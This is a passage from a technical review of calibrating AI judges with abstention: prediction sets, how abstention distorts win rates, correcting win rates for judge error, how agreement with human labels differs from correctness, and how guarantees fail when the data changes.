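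*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) calibrates thresholds for nested groups of multiple-choice questions. In its two main comparisons, this lowered the acceptance rate by 22 to 37 percentage points compared with a single threshold. The procedure takes the loosest passing threshold from a list of 100, so its guarantee has the same gap as those of other searches without a fixed order. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists other partial substitutes, including guarantees for weighted averages over items.

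Raising the overall threshold is not a reliable alternative. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested abstaining classifiers on five collections of images and texts in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Abstaining more often raised average accuracy on all five, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less or became less accurate. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, accepting only half of the items raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. On CelebA, a set of portrait photos, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more.

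Classifiers can be confidently wrong when they rely on a shortcut that usually works. An AI judge that favors long answers could be confidently wrong about pairs in which people prefer the shorter one. The team can't set a separate threshold for those pairs because it can't identify them until people have chosen.

### Prediction sets for single scores

For a judge that gives a score from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between answers, a prediction set is a range of possible human scores, and a wide range looks like a warning about that item. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used the width of the range as a measure of uncertainty. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, went further and proposed using the width to decide which individual scores to trust.

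Gupta and Kumar used 240 summaries, eight for each of 30 articles, which three people had rated on four criteria. Four judges from 2024 and early 2025 scored the same summaries. On half of the data, Gupta and Kumar measured how far each judge's score was from the rounded average of the human scores, and chose a cutoff that covered about 90% of these differences. The prediction set for a new summary contains every score that is no further from the judge's score than the cutoff. The table shows the average number of scores in the set, out of five.

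| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.82 | 3.04 | 4.97 | 4.93 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.99 | 3.62 | 4.48 | 4.76 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 3.06 | 4.47 | 4.98 | 4.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.17 | 4.51 | 4.76 | 4.99 |

All 16 combinations reached 90% coverage, but for fluency and consistency they did so by including nearly every possible score. These judges were clearly more useful for relevance than for fluency. The width of the score ranges helps compare criteria in this way, but it is much less informative about a single summary.

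For a given judge and criterion, the cutoff is the same for every summary, so the width of the set depends only on the judge's score. With a cutoff of 1, a score of 3 gives the set {2, 3, 4} and a score of 5 gives {4, 5}. Two summaries with the same score get the same width, even if people would find one easy to rate and the other hard. Gupta and Kumar suggest accepting a score when its set has at most two members. With a cutoff of 1, this rule accepts all scores of 1 and 5 and rejects the rest.

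Gupta and Kumar's main evidence that width is a guide to single items is a correlation of 0.58 between width and the judge's error, across all judges and criteria. Within each criterion, the correlation was only 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and about zero for relevance. Much of the overall correlation therefore probably arises because some criteria have both wider sets and larger errors. They also found that different judges tend to give wide sets to the same summaries, and took this as a sign that those summaries are hard to judge. But judges that give similar scores will automatically have similar widths.

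The 90% coverage is an average over summaries, which Gupta and Kumar list as a limitation. Coverage among summaries with narrow sets could be well below 90%.

Their other test gives results that do vary from item to item, and it needs no human labels. They had each judge compare an article's eight summaries in pairs, then looked for cycles, where the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of all triples formed a cycle, but between a third and two thirds of the articles had at least one. In the worst case, 17 of an article's 56 triples (30%) were cycles, more than the 25% expected from random choices. If people's preferences among three summaries are consistent, a cycle means that at least one of the judge's verdicts disagrees with them. The absence of cycles is only weak evidence that a judge agrees with people, since a judge can be consistently wrong.

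### Win rates and rankings

Developers often add up verdicts to decide which model is better, but this comparison can be wrong even when the agreement guarantee holds. Suppose people prefer chatbot version A on half of the accepted pairs and version B on the other half. The judge agrees with them on 90% of these pairs, and all of its disagreements favor A. A then wins the 50% of pairs that people gave it plus another 10%, so the judge's verdicts show a clear 60% to 40% win for A where people had a tie.

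The judge's win rate for A can be higher or lower than the human win rate by as much as the disagreement rate. At 90% agreement, a judge's win rate of 60% is compatible with a human win rate anywhere from 50% to 70%. The judge's win rate must therefore exceed 60% to show that people prefer A on the accepted pairs, and it must be higher still to allow for sampling error.

Errors in one direction are a real problem for AI judges. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a judge that marked answers as right or wrong after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. When most of the examples were correct answers, the judge accepted far more answers than people did. This inflated measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on NExT-QA, a question-answering benchmark, although the answers had not changed. An equal excess of incorrect examples had no comparable effect in the other direction.

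More verdicts don't remove this kind of bias, because they only make the biased figure more precise. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reanalyzed GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench and found that the judge systematically favored the answer shown second. Correcting for this and other biases substantially changed the estimated abilities of the models being judged, without any new data.

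On a leaderboard with many models, one model might appear in only 5% of the accepted pairs. The judge could be wrong about every one of those pairs and still agree with people on more than 90% of all accepted pairs. That model's rank could then be completely wrong.

### The effect of abstention

Abstention can distort a win rate even if every accepted verdict matches the human choice. Suppose the team has 1,000 pairs, half chat and half code. People prefer A on 60% of the chat pairs and 40% of the code pairs, so A and B are tied overall. The judge accepts 80% of the chat pairs but only 20% of the code pairs:

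| | Accepted pairs | A wins | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Code | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All accepted | 500 | 280 | 56% |

The judge reports a lead of 56% to 44% that doesn't exist, with 100% agreement.

The same can happen within a single kind of task. Jung and colleagues found that their judges tended to abstain on pairs that people found subjective, so clear wins are overrepresented among the accepted pairs. If A wins most of the clear cases and B wins most of the close ones, the judge's verdicts will make A look better than it is.

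Including the pairs on which the judge abstains corrects the win rate. In the example, people would prefer A on 44% of those 500 pairs, and the average of 56% and 44% is the correct 50%. People don't have to label all 500. A random sample of 100 would leave a margin of error of about five percentage points in the overall win rate.

### Correcting a win rate

If the team knows how often the judge errs in each direction, it can correct the win rate on the accepted pairs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which appeared at ICML in 2026, adapt a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let θ be the share of pairs on which people prefer A, and p the share that the judge gives to A. The correction uses two rates:

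- **q₁**, the share of pairs won by A according to people that the judge also gives to A (the sensitivity).
- **q₀**, the share of pairs won by B according to people that the judge also gives to B (the specificity).

The judge gives A a share q₁ of A's true wins and a share 1 − q₀ of B's, so

**p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)**

Solving for θ gives the corrected win rate:

**θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)**

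An agreement certificate supplies neither q₁ nor q₀. In each row of the next table, the judge agrees with people on 90% of pairs and gives A 60% of them:

| Disagreements | q₁ | q₀ | Corrected win rate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All favor A | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Half favor A, half favor B | 91.7% | 87.5% | 60% |
| All favor B | 85.7% | 100% | 70% |

The team can estimate both rates from its calibration pairs if every pair compares the same two versions. Suppose people preferred each version in 150 of the 300 accepted pairs, and the judge chose A in 20 of the 22 disagreements. Then q₁ is 148/150, or 98.7%, and q₀ is 130/150, or 86.7%. If the judge chooses A in 58% of 10,000 new accepted pairs, A's corrected win rate is about 52%.

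Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of human labels. Here it runs from about 49% to 56%, so the team can't say which version people prefer. Without the correction, the team would have reported 58%, plus or minus one point. These estimates of q₁ and q₀ are slightly too favorable because the team used the same pairs to choose the threshold. A fresh set of labels would avoid this.

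Lee and colleagues tested the correction on six models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and without abstention. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

At this level of accuracy, the judge may not be worth using to estimate a win rate. The team could instead count how often people prefer A in its human labels. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than this count. If the two versions are tied and q₁ and q₀ are equal, both must be above about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. Newer models may do better, but each label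 in this dataset is one person's vote, which even an excellent judge can't always predict. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The correction also assumes that q₁ and q₀ are the same on the labelled pairs and the new ones. That assumption often fails when a team estimates them on one model's answers and reuses them for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined judges that marked exam answers as right or wrong. For such a judge, q₀ + q₁ − 1 is 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it guesses. For Mistral Large on biology questions, the value was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B.

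The correction divides by this number, so at 0.09 it multiplies any error in the other figures by about eleven. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models gave a confidence interval that wrongly showed the better model as worse. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to share them. This uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

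## Agreement with labelers is not correctness

The guarantee limits how often the judge's verdict differs from the reference label, not how often the label is wrong. If people choose an answer that contains a mistake, a judge that makes the same choice counts as agreeing with them, while a judge that rejects the answer because of the mistake counts as disagreeing.

### The same verdicts under different labels

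A reference label can be one person's choice, a majority choice, an answer key, an expert's judgement, or a later outcome, such as which of two web pages sold more. Agreement rates measured against different kinds of label aren't comparable.

The difference between one person's choice and a majority choice is easy to calculate. Suppose 90% of annotators share the majority view on every accepted pair. A verdict that matches the majority then agrees with a randomly chosen annotator 90% of the time, and a verdict against the majority does so 10% of the time. If the judge matches the majority on 90% of pairs, its rate of agreement with one random annotator is

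**0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%**

This judge's verdicts meet a 90% agreement target when scored against majority labels, but the same verdicts miss it when scored against single votes. Even a judge that always matched the majority would agree with only 90% of single votes.

The majority choice of a few people can also differ from the majority choice of everyone. If opinion on a pair splits 70 to 30, at least two of three randomly chosen annotators will hold the minority view about 22% of the time.

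### From agreement to correctness

Suppose that each pair has a right answer, for example because only one of the two solutions to a mathematics problem is correct. Let a be the share of accepted items on which judge and label differ, and h the share on which the label is wrong. The judge can be wrong in two ways:

1. It differs from a label that is right.
2. It matches a label that is wrong.

If the judge differs from a wrong label, the judge is right, because there are only two choices. Let s be the share of accepted items on which this happens. The first kind of error then makes up a − s of the items and the second h − s, so the judge's error rate is a + h − 2s. The overlap s can't be negative, and it can't be larger than either a or h. As long as a + h is at most 1, this gives

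**|a − h| ≤ error rate ≤ a + h**

With a = 0.10 and h = 0.15, the judge is wrong on between 5% and 25% of accepted items:

| Where the judge differs from the label | Overlap s | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only on items with wrong labels | 10% | 5% |
| Equally often on right and wrong labels | 1.5% | 22% |
| Only on items with right labels | 0% | 25% |

The agreement rate is 90% in every row, so the certificate can't show which row applies.

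Lowering the tolerance α pushes the judge's error rate toward the labelers' error rate h rather than toward zero. If the judge matched every label, its disagreement rate a would be zero, but it would still be wrong on exactly 15% of cases.

The relevant h is the share of wrong labels among accepted items, which may differ from the share among all items. The two limits also hold with more than two choices, although the judge and the label can then both be wrong and still disagree.

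The same reasoning shows how one set of verdicts would fare under each kind of label. In the next table, the judge matches the majority choice on 90% of accepted pairs:

| Reference label | Assumed relation to the majority choice | Judge's agreement with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority choice | Identical | 90% |
| One random person's choice | 90% of people share the majority view on every pair | 82% |
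| Expert's label | Differs on 5% of pairs | 85% to 95% |
| Answer key | Differs on 15% of pairs | 75% to 95% |
| Later outcome | Differs on 50% of pairs | 40% to 60% |

### Errors that judge and labelers share

Calibration detects an error only if the judge's verdict differs from the human label. If the judge and the labelers both accept the same confidently stated false claim, calibration counts the case as an agreement, which helps the threshold pass.

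Random mistakes in the labels have the opposite effect. In the label-noise test of SCOPE mentioned earlier, Badshah and colleagues also flipped just 5% of the calibration labels and left the test labels unchanged. With a tolerance of 10%, the error rate on accepted test pairs fell from about 10% to about 5% for all twelve combinations of judge and dataset. Random flips turn far more agreements into disagreements than the reverse, so the judge looks worse than it is and the threshold becomes stricter. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, a judge with a measured disagreement rate of 10% has a real error rate of 5.6%.

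Badshah and colleagues conclude that SCOPE "does not silently violate the risk constraint under realistic label imperfection". But random flips aren't a realistic model of human mistakes, which often follow a pattern that the judge may share. If 5% of the labels are again wrong and the measured disagreement rate is 10%, but the judge repeats all the labelers' mistakes, its real error rate is 15%.

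Length is a likely source of shared errors, because both people and AI judges can favor longer answers. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) searched for length-biased labels in the HH-RLHF preference data. Among the 100 most suspicious labels, the preferred answers often contained false information, and the rejected ones were more accurate. The search picked out suspicious cases, so it doesn't show how common such labels are.

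A confidence score may not catch mistakes that labelers share. Simulated Annotators predicts what people will choose, so its score can be high on pairs where people reliably make the same mistake. A judge that was always right would disagree with every wrong label. If 15% of labels were wrong at every level of confidence, that judge would almost never pass a test that allows at most 10% disagreement.

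The team can look for shared errors by having an expert review some of the agreements. In the running example, the judge agreed with the label on 278 of 300 accepted pairs. Suppose the expert reviews the 22 disagreements and finds that the judge was right in nine of them. The expert then checks a random 100 of the 278 agreements and finds that the judge and the label were both wrong in eight. At that rate, there would be about 22 shared errors among all the agreements. Adding the 13 disagreements in which the judge was wrong gives about 35 errors in 300 pairs, or 12%, compared with a disagreement rate of 7.3%. A team that reviewed only the disagreements would miss most of these errors.

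### Who is Nicola Tesla?

Jung and colleagues print several pairs of answers on which their judges agreed with people. In one, a user asks "Who is Nicola Tesla?" The first answer is "A great electrical engineer". The second is a paragraph that calls Tesla "she" and credits Tesla with discovering alternating current. Tesla was a man, and alternating current was known before he was born. All the annotators preferred the paragraph, and so did Mistral-7B, which was confident enough to give a verdict.

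This preference is defensible because the annotators were to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness together under the guidelines, and the first answer is correct but contains almost no information. They may have noticed the errors in the paragraph and still found it more useful. But someone who read the verdict as a sign of factual accuracy would be misled, and the pair would still count as a success under the certificate.

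Another pair of answers responds to a puzzle that gives sentences in an invented language and asks for a translation of "the cat likes chicken". The example for "the cat likes milk" puts the milk first, then the cat, then the verb, so the solution is "jorr blux orto". One answer is "aka jorr fii", which means "the chicken is white". The other is "blux jorr orto", which has the right words but means "the chicken likes the cat". Again, GPT-4 and all the annotators preferred the second answer. They were probably right, since it is closer to the solution, but both answers are wrong, so choosing the better answer doesn't guarantee choosing a correct one.

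### What agreement among annotators shows

Jung and colleagues found that judges tend to abstain on subjective pairs, using a sample of 600 pairs from Chatbot Arena, each labeled by three to five annotators. The 21 annotators had passed a qualification test, and the guidelines encouraged them to look up facts when unsure. Jung and colleagues measured agreement on a pair as the share of annotators who chose the majority answer.

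With the target set at 90%, average agreement among annotators was 0.902 on the pairs that the judges accepted and 0.815 on those where they abstained. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance. The accepted and abstained pairs didn't differ significantly in the length gap between the two answers or in the number of words they shared. This is good evidence that the judges' confidence tracks human disagreement, and that they weren't simply abstaining when the two answers looked similar.

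The scale makes agreement look higher than it is in both figures. If annotators chose at random, the average share in the majority would be 75% with three annotators per pair and 69% with four or five, because some answer always gets at least half the votes. If every pair had three annotators, a figure of 0.902 would mean that annotators were unanimous on 71% of the accepted pairs and that two annotators agreed on about 80%. Annotators would be unanimous on about 45% of the abstained pairs, and two annotators would agree on 63%. So the judges probably abstained on many pairs with a clear human favorite and accepted many contested ones.

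The study had no labels for correctness, so it can't show whether the judges were more often right on the pairs they accepted. People may disagree because their tastes differ, or because few of them know the right answer. They may agree because a question is easy, or because one answer misleads them all. The Tesla pair received the highest possible agreement score.

### Labels based on correctness

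*JudgeBench* (2024) starts from the premise that crowd workers' preferences are a poor guide to factual and logical correctness on difficult knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks. It therefore converts datasets of such tasks into pairs of answers, labeled by objective correctness, and tests AI judges on them. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, did only slightly better than random guessing.

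Badshah and colleagues ran SCOPE on JudgeBench with two small judges, again with a tolerance of 10%. The table compares the results with those on Chatbot Arena, where the labels are human preferences.

| Judge and dataset | Agreement with the label without abstention | Acceptance rate | Error rate on accepted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Chatbot Arena | 76.6% | 43.0% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, JudgeBench | 58.2% | 2.3% | 5.2% |
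| Qwen2.5-14B, Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 46.6% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, JudgeBench | 60.4% | 11.4% | 5.9% |

The same judges accepted far fewer pairs from JudgeBench, where the labels track correctness. Those pairs are also much harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. On JudgeBench, the confidence scores separated correct verdicts from wrong ones poorly. Badshah and colleagues found that a random correct verdict had higher confidence than a random wrong one only 58% to 60% of the time.

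The low error rates come from very few verdicts. Badshah and colleagues describe using 2,000 pairs per dataset, but according to *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), JudgeBench has only 620, 350 with answers from GPT models and 270 with answers from Claude models. If half of the 620 pairs were used for testing, the smaller judge accepted about seven pairs per split on average. It probably accepted none in many splits, and counting those splits as zero error would lower the average error rate.

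### Labels made by another model

Even with an answer key, what counts as correct depends on how answers are compared with the key. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, where the judge can search the web before abstaining, Badshah and colleagues tried three methods. Exact match requires the same text, and token F1 requires enough words in common. In the third method, which they used for their main results, the language model Qwen2.5-7B decides whether the answer means the same as a reference answer.

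The next table shows acceptance rates for one judge, Qwen3-14B, at a tolerance of 15%. The columns differ only in the rule used to make the labels.

| Questions | Exact match | Token F1 | Label from Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 97% | 72% | 98% |
| NQ-Open | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| PopQA | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 3% | 4% | 64% |

On NQ-Open, the judge could accept more than half of the answers when a model supplied the labels, but none when the labels came from text matching. Badshah and colleagues explain that text matching marks correct answers as wrong when their wording differs from the reference answer, so the judge appears to make more errors than it does. This is plausible, and the model's labels are probably closer to the truth on these questions. But a higher acceptance rate isn't evidence of better labels, since labels with the same mistakes as the judge would also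 raise it.

Unlike the judge, Qwen2.5-7B is given the reference answers, so it is less likely to share the judge's gaps in knowledge. But its instructions are to focus on whether the final answer matches, even if the response contains additional explanation. A response that gives the right name with a false explanation can therefore count as correct. A certificate based on these labels covers agreement with how Qwen2.5-7B applies the answer key, and the certificate's documentation should state this.

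### Later outcomes

Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested an abstaining judge against A/B test results. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and counts which version leads more of them to buy or sign up. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, looked at screenshots of both versions and voted 16 to 20 times on which would win. It gave a verdict only if the vote margin was large enough. Dooskin works for the company that sells this judge, but reported many negative results and specified several of the tests in advance.

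The thresholds came from a short list of vote margins rather than from a calibration with chosen values of α and δ. The results therefore show how well confident verdicts predict outcomes but don't test the guarantee.

Dooskin measured performance with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Without abstention, the judge scored 0.14 on 330 tests. At one threshold it accepted 49% of tests, and it scored 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.56) on those with a statistically significant winner. Dooskin examined four thresholds on the same data, so the best result is probably too favorable.

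For a confirmation run, Dooskin took 109 tests left out of the earlier calibration runs and decided beforehand to accept only unanimous votes. The judge accepted 33 tests and picked the winner in 25 of them (75.8%). The new version of the page had won 31 of the 33, so always choosing it would have been right 93.9% of the time. The judge chose the old version six times and was wrong each time, and it missed both tests that the old version had won. Its kappa was −0.10. The result was inconclusive under the rule fixed in advance, because a clear answer would have required about 140 verdicts.

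The judge was consistent even though it failed to predict the winners. Its verdicts matched those of an earlier run on all 31 tests that both runs judged. Judges with a different model or prompt agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88, but with the outcomes at only about 0.2. Dooskin's explanation is that the models learned the same conventional beliefs about what makes a good web page.

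Experts seem to share such beliefs too. Dooskin asked 15 people with at least two years of experience in A/B testing to predict the winners of 50 tests. They agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.53, but were right only 48.5% of the time. Their majority choice was right in 24 of the 50 tests.

Suppose a team used this majority choice as its reference label, and its judge agreed with that label on 90% of the tests. The label is wrong on 52% of them, so the judge could be wrong on 42% to 62%. The certificate would be valid even if the verdicts were useless for predicting sales. With only 50 tests, the experts' real accuracy may be somewhat above or below chance, but it is unlikely to be high.

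Outcomes are imperfect labels as well. Of the 336 recorded winners in Dooskin's main collection, 148 came from tests with no statistically significant difference between the versions, so chance may have decided many of them. Outcomes also measure only one thing, so a page that sells more isn't necessarily clearer or more honest.

### How often human preferences differ from correctness

To use the bound, a team needs an estimate of h, and there are few good measurements. One comes from a small study in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), in which annotators compared pairs of conversations that ended in answers to the same question. They had a preference in 57 of 96 comparisons, and in 41 of those 57 (72%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 82%) they preferred the answer that a language model had scored as more correct. This supports the AI judge,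 as the paper says, but in the other 28% the annotators preferred the answer with the lower correctness score. Some of these disagreements may be the language model's mistakes rather than the annotators'.

If h were 28% on accepted items, a judge with a disagreement rate of 10% would be wrong on 18% to 38% of them. The team would have to measure the real h on accepted items, because it may differ from the h in this study. It may be lower, because a judge that abstains on contested pairs may also avoid many of the pairs that people get wrong. It may also be higher, if the judge is most confident about pairs in which one answer is persuasive but false.

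*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked the facts in 50 conversations. Most were about recommendations, emotions, politics or morals, and only 12 responses made factual claims. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error, though the sample is too small to give a reliable rate. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles attributed to real authors, so a labeler who doesn't look things up would easily miss them. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. One user dismissed correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda.

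Preference labels are probably least reliable as a measure of correctness when the labeler can't easily check the answer. A team that needs correct verdicts on such tasks should calibrate the judge on labels from an answer key or from experts who check the facts.

### Matters of taste

One could object that many judging tasks have no right answer. If a company wants to know which of two poems or greetings its customers like better, agreement with those customers is the goal. In that case h has no meaning, and a 90% agreement rate directly measures what the company wants to know.

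This reply is right for a large share of what people ask chatbots. Most of the conversations in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* were not about facts, and it makes little sense to call a preference for one recipe over another an error. The reply holds under two conditions.

Treating agreement with labelers as correctness assumes, first, that the labelers have the same tastes as the people the verdicts are meant to serve. Professional annotators may like detailed answers more than busy customers do. Majority labels also leave out minority preferences. If customers split 60 to 40 on every pair, a judge that always matches the majority agrees with 100% of the labels but still picks the answer that 40% of customers like less.

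The second condition is that the choice doesn't depend on a false belief. Someone may prefer a travel plan because it includes a museum that closed years ago, and would choose differently after learning this. Agreeing with their original choice doesn't give them what they want. Such cases may be common, because people often give correctness as a reason for their preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human choices with written reasons, found words related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "wrong", in 49.4% of the reasons, and words related to length in 31.2%. These word counts are a rough measure, but they suggest that many labelers were trying to pick the more accurate answer and could have failed by their own standard.

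Some labels are arbitrary and reflect neither correctness nor taste. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analyzed 135,634 votes that users of LMArena, the renamed Chatbot Arena, cast between April and July 2025. More than 1,000 of the prompts were only a greeting, such as "hi there". The two replies to these greetings often barely differed, yet users named a winner 79% of the time. Many of these choices were probably arbitrary, and the same user might have chosen differently a minute later. A judge can't reliably predict arbitrary choices, so they lower its measured agreement regardless of its quality.

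## Whether the guarantee carries over to new data

After calibration, the team in the running example will use its judge on answer pairs that nobody has labelled. The guarantee covers these pairs if they come from the same population as the 500 calibration pairs. It doesn't cover pairs from a different population, such as answers from next year's models. Agreement on those pairs could be above 90%, slightly below it or close to zero without contradicting the theorem.

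### What counts as a change

The population includes everything that produces an item and its label: the people who write the prompts, the models that answer them, and the labelers with their instructions. The guarantee also treats the judge as fixed, including its prompt and confidence score. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues state that any change to the task, the model under evaluation or the judge requires recalibration. Some changes are cheaper to deal with than others:

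| Change | Example | What recalibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| Models being judged | The team releases a new chatbot | New answer pairs with new labels |
| Prompts or users | More programmers start using the chatbot | New pairs with new labels, or reweighting if only the mix has changed |
| Labelers or instructions | Experts replace crowd workers | New labels, but the old pairs will do |
| The judge | The provider updates the model, or the team edits its prompt | No new labels, only a new run of the judge on the old pairs |

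Updating the judge ends the guarantee, even if the new version is better. The team can easily miss an update because a provider can replace a model without changing its name. If the new version is generally more confident, then at a threshold of 0.85 it will give verdicts on pairs where the old version would have abstained. The team can recalibrate on its existing 500 pairs as long as nobody used those pairs' labels to develop or choose the new version.

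Training a chatbot to get favorable verdicts from the judge also changes the population of outputs, because answers that the judge overrates become more common. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats this optimization pressure as a separate problem from an ordinary change of subject matter.

### What random splits can't test

The random splits described earlier make the calibration and test items exchangeable, whatever the dataset contains, so they cannot show whether the guarantee holds when the population changes.

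Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs from old chatbots, on which the judge agrees with people 95% of the time, and 1,000 pairs from new chatbots, on which it agrees 75% of the time. A random half used for calibration contains about 500 of each, so the procedure sets a stricter threshold to account for the judge's lower agreement on the new chatbots. But a team that calibrates its judge in January has no answers from a chatbot that comes out in June. To imitate that situation, a researcher would have to calibrate only on the old chatbots and test on the new ones. Repeating the random split 1,000 times doesn't imitate it, because every split mixes old and new chatbots.

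A success rate near 90% on random splits is useful evidence that the researchers implemented the procedure correctly, but it doesn't show much about how long a threshold will remain valid.

### Excluded ties

Filtering the calibration data can make it differ from real use from the start. In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues remove all pairs that people called a tie, then sample 2,000 of the remaining pairs per benchmark. They remove ties because their judge can only answer "A" or "B", and they follow Jung and colleagues, who also removed ties from some of their data. In real use, nobody knows in advance which pairs people would call a tie, so the judge will receive those pairs too.

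Suppose the team also removed ties before calibration, and that its judge accepts 60% of untied pairs and agrees with people on 91% of those. Among 1,000 new pairs, people would call 200 a tie. The judge accepts 480 of the 800 untied pairs and agrees with people on about 437 of them. What happens to the overall rate depends on how many ties it accepts:

| Share of ties accepted | Accepted pairs in total | Agreement if every verdict on a tie counts as a disagreement | Agreement if labelers must choose and pick at random |
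|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 87% | 89% |
| 30% | 540 | 81% | 86% |
| 60% | 600 | 73% | 83% |

If verdicts on ties count as disagreements, the judge can accept only five of the 200 ties before agreement falls below 90%.

The team can't rely on the confidence score being low on ties, although a good score should be. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a related case in *SHIFT-JEV*, using language models that choose from a fixed list of options. They removed the correct option from some items, so every possible answer was wrong. With a threshold calibrated for a 10% error rate, their system still answered about 60% of these items.

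If people find two answers equally good, the judge's choice between them does no harm when it only decides which one to show a user. But if a team is counting wins to compare chatbots, a judge that tends to pick the longer answer when people see a tie will make the wordier chatbot look better.

The team can avoid the problem by keeping ties in the calibration set and counting any verdict on them as a disagreement. This lowers the measured agreement. On Auto-J, which includes ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on 63.2% of pairs when it had to judge all of them, compared with 77.8% on Chatbot Arena. Jung and colleagues suggest the tie label as a possible reason, though the two datasets differ in other ways too. If the team leaves out pairs for other reasons, such as labelers skipping them as too difficult, the guarantee won't cover such pairs in use either.

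### A changed mix of items

Agreement can fall below the target even if the judge performs exactly as before on every kind of item. In an earlier example, the judge agreed with people on 95% of accepted chat pairs and 50% of accepted code pairs. With 10% code, the overall rate was 90.5%. If code rises to 20% of accepted pairs, the rate becomes

**0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%**

At 30% code, agreement with humans is 81.5%. The judge misses its 90% target once code exceeds 11.1% of accepted pairs, an increase of little more than one percentage point. If the judge accepts code as often as chat, its acceptance rate doesn't change as the share of code grows, so the team can't use that rate to detect the problem.

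*CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) studied changes in the mix of answer sources, using prediction sets for whether a judge's verdict is correct. A set that contains both "correct" and "incorrect" amounts to abstention. The study took 60% of its answers from one source and 20% from each of two others, then changed which source supplied the 60%. Observed coverage fell below the 90% target in 44 of 336 such changes. It still fell below the target in 27 after a correction for the exact change in the mix, so the change itself probably accounts for fewer than half of the failures. Average coverage was 95.4%, so a moderate change could lower it without taking it below the target.

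Moving a judge from one task to another changes more than the mix of items, and it reduced coverage more. Across 336 such moves, coverage averaged 88.2% and was below 90% in 128 of them.

### Tests on changed data

Few tests have directly checked the guarantee on changed data, and the most favorable ones involve mild changes. Jung and colleagues randomly divided the models in their Chatbot Arena sample into two groups, calibrated their cascade on answers from one group, and tested it on answers from the other. They repeated this 1,000 times. At an 80% target, agreement averaged 80.8%, and the cascade met the target in 90.8% of runs. Across targets from 70% to 90%, the share of runs that met the target was never below 90.7%. The cascade abstained more often when the models differed, accepting 55.4% of pairs at an 85% target, compared with 63.2% when the models were the same.

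Only the models changed in this test. The questions still came from the same website, and single users still voted on the answers in the same way. The models were split at random, so neither group was systematically newer or better. Next year's models will probably be stronger, and their answers may differ in ways that are harder to judge.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent, in the same way as the paper's results on unchanged data. At a 90% agreement target, the cascade accepted 31.8% of pairs. Accepting that many should require at least 93.7% agreement on the calibration pairs, yet agreement on the test pairs averaged only 90.1%, and 90.7% of the runs still met the target.

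The other favorable test comes from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, in which an unsure judge searches the web. Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches about three months later for 2,000 questions from each of two datasets. The search results had changed considerably. On average, 47% of the distinct pages in the old and new top-three lists appeared in both for TriviaQA, and 40% for HotpotQA. With the original thresholds, the average error rate still stayed below the target in every setting. At a target of 10%, it rose from 8% to 9% on TriviaQA and fell from 5% to 3% on HotpotQA.

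This is reassuring for a team worried about search results changing over time, but the questions, answers, reference labels and judge all stayed the same. The new results probably contained much the same information on different pages.

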